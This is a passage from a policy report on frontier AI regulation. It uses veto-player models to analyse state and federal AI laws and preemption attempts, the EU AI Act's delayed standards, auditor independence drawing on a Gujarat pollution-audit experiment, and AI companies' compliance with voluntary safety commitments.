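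A governor who can demand changes to a bill has more influence than one who can only sign or veto it. Suppose existing policy is at 1 on a scale and the governor's ideal is 4. A governor who can only say yes or no will accept anything up to 7, which is as far from 4 as existing policy is, so the legislature can send a bill at 7 and get it signed. A governor who can demand amendments before signing can push the outcome towards 4. New York's legislators still kept some of what they wanted, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new state office to oversee developers.

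### Colorado's law that never took effect

A law can still be delayed or weakened after a governor signs it. Colorado passed an AI Act in May 2024 to protect people from discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. In August 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026, as the European Union later did with parts of its own AI Act. Then xAI and the Justice Department sued to stop it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice.

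Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) as saying the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

According to veto player theory, it should be hard to weaken a law that any veto player still supports. But plaintiffs can weaken a law without winning in court, because its supporters may be more willing to compromise when it might be struck down. Suppose that, on a scale where higher numbers mean stricter rules, the 2024 act was at 6, a legislator's ideal was also 6, and policy would fall to 1 if a court struck the act down. With a 50 percent chance of that happening, the legislator expects policy to end up 2.5 points from the ideal on average, and would be better off with any replacement above 3.5 that was certain to survive.

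The lawsuits probably explain only part of what happened. The legislature had already delayed the act before they were filed, and Polis had expressed reservations when he signed it. Slight pressure may be enough to delay or weaken a law that nobody with a veto is keen to defend.

### Attempts to override the states

Congress can stop states from regulating a subject, which is called preemption, because federal law prevails over state law when the two conflict. Supporters of preemption have also followed Bowen's advice. They tried much the same thing twice and then, like Wiener, began to ask for less.

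| Attempt | What states would have lost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, July 2025 | The power to enforce their AI laws for ten years | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Annual defence bill, late 2025 | Much the same | House Republicans dropped the idea |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on how developers build models, for three years | The authors split the draft into separate bills |
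| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on frontier developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Trahan began rewriting it |
| FRONTIER Act rewrite, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | No full text yet |

The 99–1 vote crossed party lines. Fox News' *State-level AI rules survive — for now — as Senate sinks moratorium* credits three Republican senators, Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Ron Johnson, with joining to block the moratorium. Blackburn, who led them, wanted federal protections for children first. In March 2026, she proposed her own bill, which would override state laws but also protect children, creators and conservative speech. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes this combination as an attempt to overcome the earlier resistance. Bundling can therefore also give a player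 who would refuse preemption alone a reason to accept it.

After the first two attempts failed, President Trump acted without Congress and signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also required the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, and made states that have them ineligible for some of the money in a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme.

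A president can issue an order without anyone's agreement, but an order can't repeal a state law, as Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, argued days after the signing. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where they conflict with it. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to override state laws either. California, New York and Illinois have kept their frontier laws, so the order seems to have worked mainly as a threat. States that want the broadband money may hesitate to pass new laws, and a state that expects a federal lawsuit may accept a weaker law, as Colorado's example suggests.

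The June 2026 draft met objections from both sides. It would have required large developers to hire auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group still thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year preemption of state laws. Fiefia, who signed the letter, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

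### What the FRONTIER Act offers each side

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, developers would face stricter rules than those in the three state laws in exchange for having a single set to follow. Federal officials would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which California leaves largely to developers. The biggest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside body to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Breaking these rules could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could cost as much as 30 separate violations in California. The limit for violating an emergency order would be $10 million per violation per day.

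In return, states could no longer have imposed new duties in these areas. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presented this as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulations. States would have lost little protection at first, since the federal rules were stricter, but they could not have added stricter rules later if the federal ones proved too weak.

The scale shows why such a trade might work. With existing policy at 5, players at 3, 6 and 8 can't agree on any change. Now suppose the player at 3 values a single national standard as much as two points of strictness. Existing policy is already two points from its ideal, so it will accept a law up to four points away, at 7, if that law replaces the state laws. The player at 6 accepts anything from 5 to 7, and the player at 8 accepts anything above 5. A law between 5 and 7 can now pass, as long as the players who want strict rules don't care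 too much about losing the states' freedom to go further.

On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version of the proposal with "floor preemption", which would raise states with weaker protections to the federal standard and let more protective state laws survive. The July version would hold every state to the federal standard, even those with stronger laws. Politico reported that the rewrite would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build new models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

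A floor protects states that want to do more, but it removes most of what the player at 3 was getting in return, so that player will again refuse anything above 5 and nothing can pass. But the rewrite may be an opening bid that Trahan could trade away later.

Someone would also have to decide which state laws are more protective. A 72-hour deadline for incident reports is clearly stricter than a 15-day one. It is much harder to compare a state law that requires faster reports but no audits with a federal law that requires audits but allows slower reports, and developers would have a strong incentive to ask a court to decide.

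### Congress from January 2027

Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026 and will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They take over in January. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, so supporters of the FRONTIER Act would have to introduce it again.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress from Republicans in the election, so they will control committees and decide what reaches the floor. A bill that only overrides state laws has little chance in a Democratic House. Trump can still veto bills. He said before the election that he would "become Mr. Veto" if Democrats won, and added that "at some point we'll probably make deals", according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026).

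Suppose the president is the player at 3, existing policy is at 2 and the Democrats replace the players at 6 and 8 with players at 9. The limit on what can pass is still 4. The Democrats could override the president's veto with two thirds of the votes in both chambers, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. They would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The 99–1 vote shows that senators of both parties can unite on AI, but Republicans who voted to remove one clause from a budget bill might not defy their own president over a whole law. The Democrats are also four votes short of the 60 they normally need to end debate in the Senate.

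Multiplying the chances of each approval gives a similar answer. If six congressional steps each have an 80 percent chance and the president has a 10 percent chance of signing, the law has less than a 3 percent chance of passing. Making all six steps certain would raise that only to 10 percent. For a law of this kind, securing the president's agreement would improve the chances more than any change to the congressional process.

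A serious incident could persuade him to give it, as the hacks of summer 2026 seem to have helped bring about the White House Accord. Democrats could also attach AI rules to bills he needs, such as the 12 spending bills that fund the government or the annual defence bill, which Republicans tried to use for their moratorium. Without a serious incident or a bill of this kind, a strict federal law before 2029 seems unlikely.

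Democrats can also obstruct each other. As of October, Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House, hadn't ruled out a special AI committee, but Lau and colleagues note reports that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own authority. A committee chair can delay a bill without a vote by refusing to schedule a hearing.

The president can't veto the hearings and subpoenas that Congress can use to force companies to reveal what they know about their models. He can't veto state laws either. Democrats gained six governorships in November, giving them 30, and won full control of six more state governments. In those states, fewer of the people who can block a law are likely to oppose new AI rules. But one-party control doesn't guarantee that a bill will become law. In California, Governor Newsom vetoed State Senator Wiener's AI safety bill, SB 1047, although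 both are Democrats.

### The case for vetoes

Vetoes stop bad rules as well as good ones. In a hypothetical set of 200 bills, 100 would do more good than harm and 100 would do more harm than good. Suppose a veto player blocks 70 of the bad bills and 30 of the good ones. If the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, this is a clear gain. A second player that blocks the remaining bills at the same rates stops 21 more of each, for no net gain. A third stops about 6 more bad bills and 15 more good ones, so adding it does more harm than good.

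The harm done by blocking a good law or passing a bad one depends on the subject. A legislature can repeal a bad reporting rule the next year, but nobody can undo a catastrophe that a good rule would have prevented. But a bad rule can also do lasting damage if it drives developers out of a state or gives official approval to a weak test.

The veto of SB 1047 is weaker evidence for this defence than it first appears. Newsom objected to judging danger by a model's size, but SB 53, which he signed, also identifies frontier models by the computation used to train them. The flaw he named remained in SB 53 but mattered less, because publishing a safety plan for a harmless model costs less than auditing it. Colorado may be a better example, because its legislators replaced the act before companies had to comply with it, though EPIC would say that they removed the useful parts.

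The industry argues for federal preemption on the grounds that differing state laws are expensive. CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding them would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, not just those for frontier developers. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

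At a panel in December, CCIA head Matt Schruers gave the more concrete example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it. He also warned that states might define AI products differently and that the costs would fall hardest on small businesses. Butler, quoted in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), replied that Congress could match the strongest state protections and leave direct conflicts to the ordinary rules of preemption.

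Differences between state laws have probably been only a modest burden on frontier developers so far. The main duties in California and New York apply only to large developers, and New York copied much of California's text. A company that meets New York's reporting deadline also meets California's. If more states write their own rules, developers may follow the strictest one everywhere. That would limit the burden, but one state's legislators would then be setting policy for the whole country, which people elsewhere could reasonably resent.

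## Agencies, standards bodies and auditors between the law and the developer

After a law passes, an agency writes guidance, a standards body turns the law's broad duties into technical specifications, and an auditor checks what the developer has done. All three can delay or weaken the law, though none can repeal it.

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) describes regulation as a relationship between three parties instead of two. A regulator makes a rule, a target has to follow it, and an intermediary works with the regulator, directly or indirectly, to affect what the target does. In Illinois, the legislature is the regulator, a frontier developer is the target, and the auditor that SB 315 requires is an intermediary. An agency can be both an intermediary and a regulator, because it applies the legislature's law and often makes its own rules.

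Regulators use intermediaries to get what they lack, which Abbott and colleagues list as practical capacity (including access to the target), expertise, independence and legitimacy. An intermediary may have some of these without the others. For example, a former OpenAI engineer may know very well how to test OpenAI's models, but outsiders will question her independence.

Intermediaries often form chains, as when an accreditation body approves the auditors who check companies. Dilution, the weakening of a rule's demands between its proposal and its application, can build up along a chain. If a standards body turns 80 percent of a law's demands into specifications, auditors check 80 percent of those, and the agency acts on 80 percent of the problems the auditors find, only about 51 percent of the original demands are enforced.

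Intermediaries also tell regulators which rules are unclear or too expensive to follow, and they may pass on the targets' complaints. In the European Union, problems at the standards bodies contributed to a change in the law.

### Late standards and the EU's AI omnibus

The EU's AI Act requires companies to manage risks, use suitable data and allow human oversight for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. The Act describes these duties in general terms. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, harmonised standards translate these duties into technical specifications. A company that follows a harmonised standard may presume that its system meets the matching legal requirements. A company can comply without one, but then it has to prove on its own that its methods are good enough.

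The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, to write the standards. Their joint committee brought together businesses, researchers, consumer groups and others from more than 20 countries, and soon fell behind. The committee's secretariat told national governments in a presentation that the work was late because the standards were complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025). Adam Leon Smith, who chairs an AI standards consortium, also described heated disputes over working methods and who could take part.

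| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, due by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| Second quarter of 2025 | The Commission makes a new request, with a deadline of August 2026 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC shorten their procedure |
| 2 February 2026 | The Commission misses its own deadline for guidance on which systems are high-risk |
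| 27 July 2026 | The AI omnibus, which postpones the high-risk duties, enters into force |
| 30 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC announce the first finished standard |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start date for most high-risk duties |
| 14 October 2026 | The first standard gains legal effect |

CEN and CENELEC tried to catch up by skipping the final vote on any draft that did well in public consultation. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the drafters would address comments from the consultation in the next version. Companies would get a standard sooner, but it might contain flaws that people had already pointed out. The bodies also gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members had warned that these shortcuts could undermine consensus.

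The Commission was also late with its guidance on high-risk AI. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that February was the second deadline the Commission had missed, and that several countries hadn't yet chosen a body to enforce the Act. Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, had told the European Parliament in January that "these standards are not ready" and that the omnibus would allow more time for them.

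Legislators gave the same explanation in the European Union's omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They wrote that delays in standards and national enforcement arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They postponed the duties for most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and delayed those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, until 2 August 2028.

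The missing standards were probably only one cause of the delay. Support for a delay was already growing in the summer of 2025, while Commission representatives were still promising to keep to the timetable, according to the IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*. Companies that disliked the duties could now argue that nobody had told them how to comply, which was largely true. The standards bodies could not block the law and may not have wanted to, but their lateness gave those who could a respectable reason to postpone it.

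The postponed duties on most high-risk systems will apply for 20 of the 36 months from August 2026. Even if every company complies fully from the day they take effect, the timing measure introduced at the start of this report will be 56 percent.

The EU also had good reasons to wait. Without standards, large companies would have paid lawyers to guess what the Act required and small ones might have given up, and some countries had no authority to check the results. But the EU could have started the duties on time and still protected companies from the delay in standards, by promising those that made a reasonable effort that it would not fine them until, say, six months after the relevant standard appeared.

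The EU came closer to this approach with general-purpose models, whose providers include the frontier developers. These providers' duties began in August 2025, and the omnibus left them in force. Verdict reported that the Commission's AI Office started enforcing them a year later. The omnibus also expanded the office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). National Law Review therefore warns companies against treating the omnibus as a broad pause.

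These duties didn't have to wait for harmonised standards because the Act allows providers to show compliance through a code of practice in the meantime. The code was also late, arriving about ten weeks after its May 2025 deadline. But the Act allowed the Commission to write common rules if the code wasn't ready by August, so a longer delay couldn't have stopped the duties from applying.

The first finished standard covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to keep its systems within the rules. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it three days after the omnibus took effect. The standard gained legal effect in October, according to Digital Policy Alert, about ten weeks after the original start date. If the other standards had been as close to completion, a 16-month delay would have been hard to justify.

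### What counts as "adequate" in the Code of Practice

An intermediary that meets its deadline can still weaken a rule by interpreting it narrowly. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, but doesn't define the word. The independent experts who drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice had to spell out what it meant. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, took comments from companies, researchers and campaigners, and finished in July 2025.

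The third draft asked developers to reach at least the third level, or an equivalent, on a five-level scale of security for model weights from the research organisation RAND. A developer at that level should be able to stop well-resourced criminals and disloyal employees, but not the most capable governments.

The final Code has no minimum level on this scale. Each developer sets its own security goal by naming the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a government, so it keeps much of the third level's content. But an official can no longer ask whether a developer has reached an agreed level. If one developer plans for a small criminal gang and another for a large one, the official first has to argue about whether it was reasonable to plan for only the smaller gang.

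The drafters also changed the commitment on outside testing. The first draft called for independent experts to test models with systemic risk before release. The final Code also calls for qualified outside evaluators, but a developer can go without them if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and couldn't find anyone suitable.

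The first exemption is sensible because evaluators are scarce and should spend their time on new dangers. The second is easier to abuse because a developer can make its search for an evaluator fail by offering low fees or restrictive terms. An official would then have to distinguish this from a real shortage.

It doesn't follow that the final Code was worse. Negotiators often open with more than they expect to get, and a developer could refuse to sign. If a strict code requires ten tests and two of five developers sign, they run 20 tests between them. A weaker code with six tests produces 30 if all five sign. The calculation is crude because developers that don't sign still have to comply with the Act and may run tests of their own. (The next section looks at who signed.)

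### Offices with too few people

An agency can fully support a law and still lack the staff to apply it. The Commission planned for about 140 staff when it set up the AI Office in 2024. In 2025 the office had more than 125, including technical specialists, lawyers, economists and administrative assistants, and only some worked on the safety of general-purpose models. Its initial budget was reportedly about €46.5 million. It can also call on a new scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who add knowledge but have other jobs.

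The American office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has less money. It tests models for the Commerce Department and had an operating budget of $15 million in July 2026. Axios reported an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that CAISI needed $84 million a year to carry out the president's AI action plan, which would mean it had about 18 percent of what it needed. The plan gives CAISI work besides testing, so the shortfall for testing alone may be smaller. The developer in the earlier examples, with revenue of $40 billion a year, takes in $15 million about every three hours.

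Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Axios that less than 1 percent of people with AI doctorates go into government. A larger budget would help CAISI compete for them, but civil service pay limits and slow hiring might still deter many.

A shortage of staff lowers p, the chance that a violation leads to a penalty. In the earlier example, a $1.2 billion fine was enough to enforce a duty that cost $300 million to meet only if p was at least 25 percent. If an agency has enough testers to examine 12 of the 30 models that developers release in a year, and its tests catch half of the violations in those models, p is 20 percent and the developer breaks the rule. If the agency hired 50 percent more testers and could examine 18 models, p would rise to 30 percent and the developer would comply, with no change in the law.

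An agency can also borrow resources from the companies, such as the staff and computing power that Anthropic promised after the Fable 5 shutdown. That help is valuable, but testers who need the cooperation of the company they are testing may be reluctant to upset it.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on how much auditors' dependence on their clients matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, highly polluting plants there had to get an annual environmental audit from an auditor they hired and paid themselves. The state tried to keep auditors honest by certifying them every two years, limiting them to three consecutive years at the same plant, and threatening to decertify those who filed false reports.

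Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative. Their sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put about half of the plants under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
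2. Auditors received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central pool. Plants under the old rules paid about $480 on average, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 percent of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

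Auditors under the old rules often reported pollution levels just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for fine-particle air pollution, while the independent engineers found that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Some auditors probably took no measurements.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and were more honest under the new ones, so the improvement can't have come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

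Plants under the new rules also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this difference, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because other measurements at those plants were also very high.

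The share of pollution readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so they had the most to fear from an honest report. Many of the dirtiest plants remained over the limit despite their reductions, so a study that measured only compliance would have missed most of the benefit.

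Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Auditors reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the bonuses had no separate control group. The researchers expect the changes to depend on each other. For example, a plant could still bribe an auditor who received a generous fixed fee if nobody repeated the measurements.

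The old audits were of little use even though Gujarat's regulator was willing to punish plants. About a tenth of the plants had lost their electricity or water connection at least once in the year before the experiment. Better audits would have had less effect if the regulator had ignored them.

### Who should choose an AI developer's auditor

An AI law could copy each part of the Gujarat package.

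| In Gujarat | For frontier developers |
|---|---|
| Researchers assigned auditors at random | A state agency assigns an approved auditor to each developer |
| Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool | Developers pay a levy, and the agency pays the auditors |
| Independent engineers repeated 20 percent of measurements | Government testers rerun a sample of the tests on the same version of the model |
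| More accurate auditors earned more | The agency pays more, or gives more work, to auditors whose results hold up |

If ten developers were each audited once a year, repeating 20 percent of the audits would add two, which even a small agency could manage. The comparison is limited because competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model's safeguards are strong enough, whereas two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers. It would be safer to base an auditor's pay only on results that someone else can reproduce, such as test scores.

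Illinois' audit duty begins in January 2028. If each developer chooses and pays its auditor, as companies usually do, the auditor will have the same reason to please its client as the auditors in Gujarat did. The pressure may be greater because the market is so small. A specialist firm that audits three frontier developers for equal fees would lose a third of its income if one of them left.

Concern for their reputations does not always keep auditors honest. Large audit firms might reply that their reputations are worth more than any one client, and journalists and rivals will certainly read a report on OpenAI more closely than anyone read a report on a textile factory in Surat. But the accounting firm Arthur Andersen still approved the energy company Enron's misleading accounts, and the scandal destroyed the firm. Reputation also works only if somebody eventually discovers that an audit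 was wrong, and a developer with a dangerous model may, by luck, avoid an accident for years.

California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to join a public register and given people a way to report misconduct. That would help companies avoid known offenders. But the auditors in Gujarat already had official certificates they could lose, and most of their false reports went unpunished because hardly anyone checked them. A register would work better if the state also repeated some of the audits.

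SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. Certified developers would have gained some protection in injury lawsuits. This arrangement could attract expert bodies that update their standards faster than a legislature can. But if several bodies compete for customers, a developer can choose the most lenient one, and the legal protection gives it more reason to do so. A state could reduce this problem by assigning each developer to a body, or by withdrawing approval from any body that certifies developers whose models keep failing government tests.

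In his September 2026 essay, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would host outside evaluators inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work at a developer every day can see models before release and notice when staff skip a test, while an annual auditor sees mainly the records the developer has kept.

Working closely with a company can also erode the evaluator's independence. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to remain impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. An evaluator who works with the engineers every day may start to share their view of which risks are serious. The company's power to end the arrangement is a more concrete problem, because an evaluator who expects to be removed after a critical report has a reason to soften it.

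The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed its own inspectors at nuclear power plants. The plants' owners pay most of the commission's costs through fees, but the commission employs the inspectors, decides where they work and reassigns them after a few years. An AI company could voluntarily come close to this arrangement by letting an outside body choose its evaluators, paying several years of fees in advance, and allowing the evaluators to report serious problems to the government without the company's permission. The signatories of the White House Accord could do the same for the auditors they have agreed to hire by 31 December.

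*Enriching the RIT Framework* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) likewise emphasises how intermediaries are selected and by whom. Having the government choose the auditor wouldn't remove every conflict of interest, because an administration that wanted to punish a developer could assign it a hostile one. Anthropic might fear this after its dispute with the Pentagon. Random assignment from an approved list protects both the developer and the public, provided that neither the developer nor the government controls the list.

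### Capture and honest expertise

Abbott and colleagues define capture as one party in regulation dominating another, so that the second can't do its job independently. The term usually refers to companies controlling their regulator, but the three-party model allows for other kinds. A developer can capture its auditor without capturing the agency. An audit industry can capture an agency by persuading it to require the most profitable audits. Inspection firms, for example, prefer checking documents to visiting sites because it costs less, so they press for rules that an auditor can check on paper. They would benefit from an AI audit law that focuses on whether a safety framework contains the right headings.

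A government can also capture an intermediary, and an auditor that fears the government is not much more useful than one that fears the developer. A government might hire an evaluator to make its inaction look like supervision, or press one to approve a model that the armed forces want.

Developers know things that nobody else does, so heavy industry involvement isn't proof of capture. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know their models' limitations and common failures, while the businesses that use the models often don't. Microsoft funded their research, but the point is hard to dispute. Officials who refuse to talk to developers may require a test that doesn't work, or miss a danger that engineers in the field already know about.

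*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares industry-run certification with government standards, drawing on expert interviews and a study of seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It predicts that a certification scheme run by AI companies would probably have more lenient requirements than a government one, because strict requirements discourage companies from joining. But companies might more sincerely follow rules they had helped to write, and the rules would suit the way they work. The paper predicts that government standards backed by law would achieve the most security, at the highest cost to industry. These are informed predictions, because no frontier AI scheme of either kind existed to measure.

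The change to the Code's security commitment shows how hard it can be to tell capture from expert advice. Developers may have explained that RAND's third level was too vague to test or would take years to reach, in which case the drafters were right to listen. Or the drafters may have given way because they needed the largest companies to sign. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, complained in 2025 that model providers had workshops with the drafters that other participants didn't get, but one would expect extra meetings under either explanation.

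The usefulness of what companies tell drafters depends partly on whether the drafters can check it. They can treat a developer's claim that a security measure would take three years as expertise if an independent engineer can examine the plans and judge whether that is realistic. Otherwise they have to take the developer's word for it and can't tell good advice from self-interest, even if nobody has acted improperly. This is another reason to give agencies their own technical staff.

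Publishing comments and the reasons for each change would also help, since outsiders could then challenge weak arguments. The EU's Ombudsman questioned the European Commission about how transparent and inclusive the drafting of its AI standards was. Some security details have to stay secret, but drafters can usually explain why they removed a minimum level without revealing how to break into a data centre.

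Drafters can also learn from rival developers. If four companies say a test is impossible and a fifth already runs it, the drafters can ask the fifth how it does so. This works less well when all five would save money by dropping the test. The fifth may also be exaggerating to put its competitors at a disadvantage, so the drafters could ask it to demonstrate the test to engineers from the other four, who have a strong incentive to find its faults.

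## What frontier developers have complied with so far

Researchers have scored AI companies' compliance several times, mostly from documents that the companies published. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the first comprehensive study of the eight commitments that President Biden's White House obtained from 2023 onward. It turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point on an indicator if it had published enough evidence by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 16 signatories, agreed 76 percent of the time, and resolved their disagreements with their co-authors.

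The average score was 53 percent, but that includes companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, which don't train frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta averaged 77 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. xAI was not a signatory.

Companies did worst at showing that they protect model weights from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none met all three indicators. (Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. The higher figure can't be right, since five companies meeting at most two indicators each could earn only 10 of the 48 available points, or 21 percent.)

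A zero here is hard to interpret because some companies may have kept the promise without telling anyone. They had promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting, and describing their security in detail might help thieves.

High scores can mislead too. The highest average, 92 percent, was for marking AI-generated images and sound so that people can identify them. But half of the companies made no image or audio models, so they could easily score well. Without this commitment, the overall average would fall to about 47 percent.

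The study also can't show how much the promises changed what companies did, because it has no scores from before they signed. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, for example, but Wang and colleagues point out that the market rewards such reporting anyway.

### Safety frameworks and safety grades

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine leading companies, seven of which had signed. By 3 June 2026, five of those seven had published a framework. The Chinese company Z.ai and the French company Mistral still hadn't, 16 months after the deadline.

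xAI was only nominally on time. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group The Midas Project, xAI's February 2025 draft consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version followed in August.

The Seoul pledge can't have prompted all five frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google published its first framework four days before the summit, perhaps because the summit was coming. Only Meta and xAI had none beforehand, so their frameworks are the best evidence that the pledge changed anything.

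The signatories' other main promise, to hold back models that exceeded their own risk thresholds, has fared worse. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally.

| Developer | White House indicators met, end of 2024 | Seoul safety framework, June 2026 | EU Code of Practice | Safety Index score (maximum 4.3), 2026 |
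|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Published, substantially implemented | Signed | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | Published, implementation in progress | Signed | 2.28 |
| Google | 77% | Published, implementation in progress | Signed | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | Published, substantially implemented | Declined | 1.32 |
| xAI | Not a signatory | Published, implementation in progress | Signed one chapter | 0.65 |
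| Mistral | Not a signatory | Not published | Signed | 0.33 |

Some of these entries rely on what the companies reported about themselves. For example, the claim that Anthropic has substantially implemented its framework comes from Anthropic's answer to a survey.

The index scores don't measure compliance, so a company could obey every law that applies to it and still get a C. Seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators, ranging from dangerous-capability tests to military work, and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The Institute, which campaigns for stronger control of advanced AI, acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say and that poor transparency can be difficult to distinguish from poor practice.

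Even so, the scores suggest that a signature is a poor guide to a company's safety practices. Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the whole EU Code but ranked last of the nine companies, while Meta refused to sign the Code and ranked fourth.

### Refusing to sign the EU's Code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Meta declined to sign any of them. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected especially to the copyright rules.

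Three of the five best-known American frontier developers signed the whole Code, and four signed its chapter on catastrophic risk. The Act still binds all five, including Meta on safety and xAI on copyright. By not signing the whole Code, Meta and xAI lose a recognised way of proving that they comply with the parts they left out, and they may have to answer more information requests from the European Commission.

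Meta may turn out to resemble Cedar, the hypothetical developer that signs nothing but follows the rule anyway. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta was one of five companies that published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. This is consistent with binding law affecting companies that refuse voluntary codes, though Meta's Seoul pledge could also explain it.

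### Did OpenAI break California's law?

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as having "High" cyber capability. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model, and that OpenAI had released it without them. If the allegation is correct, OpenAI also broke SB 53.

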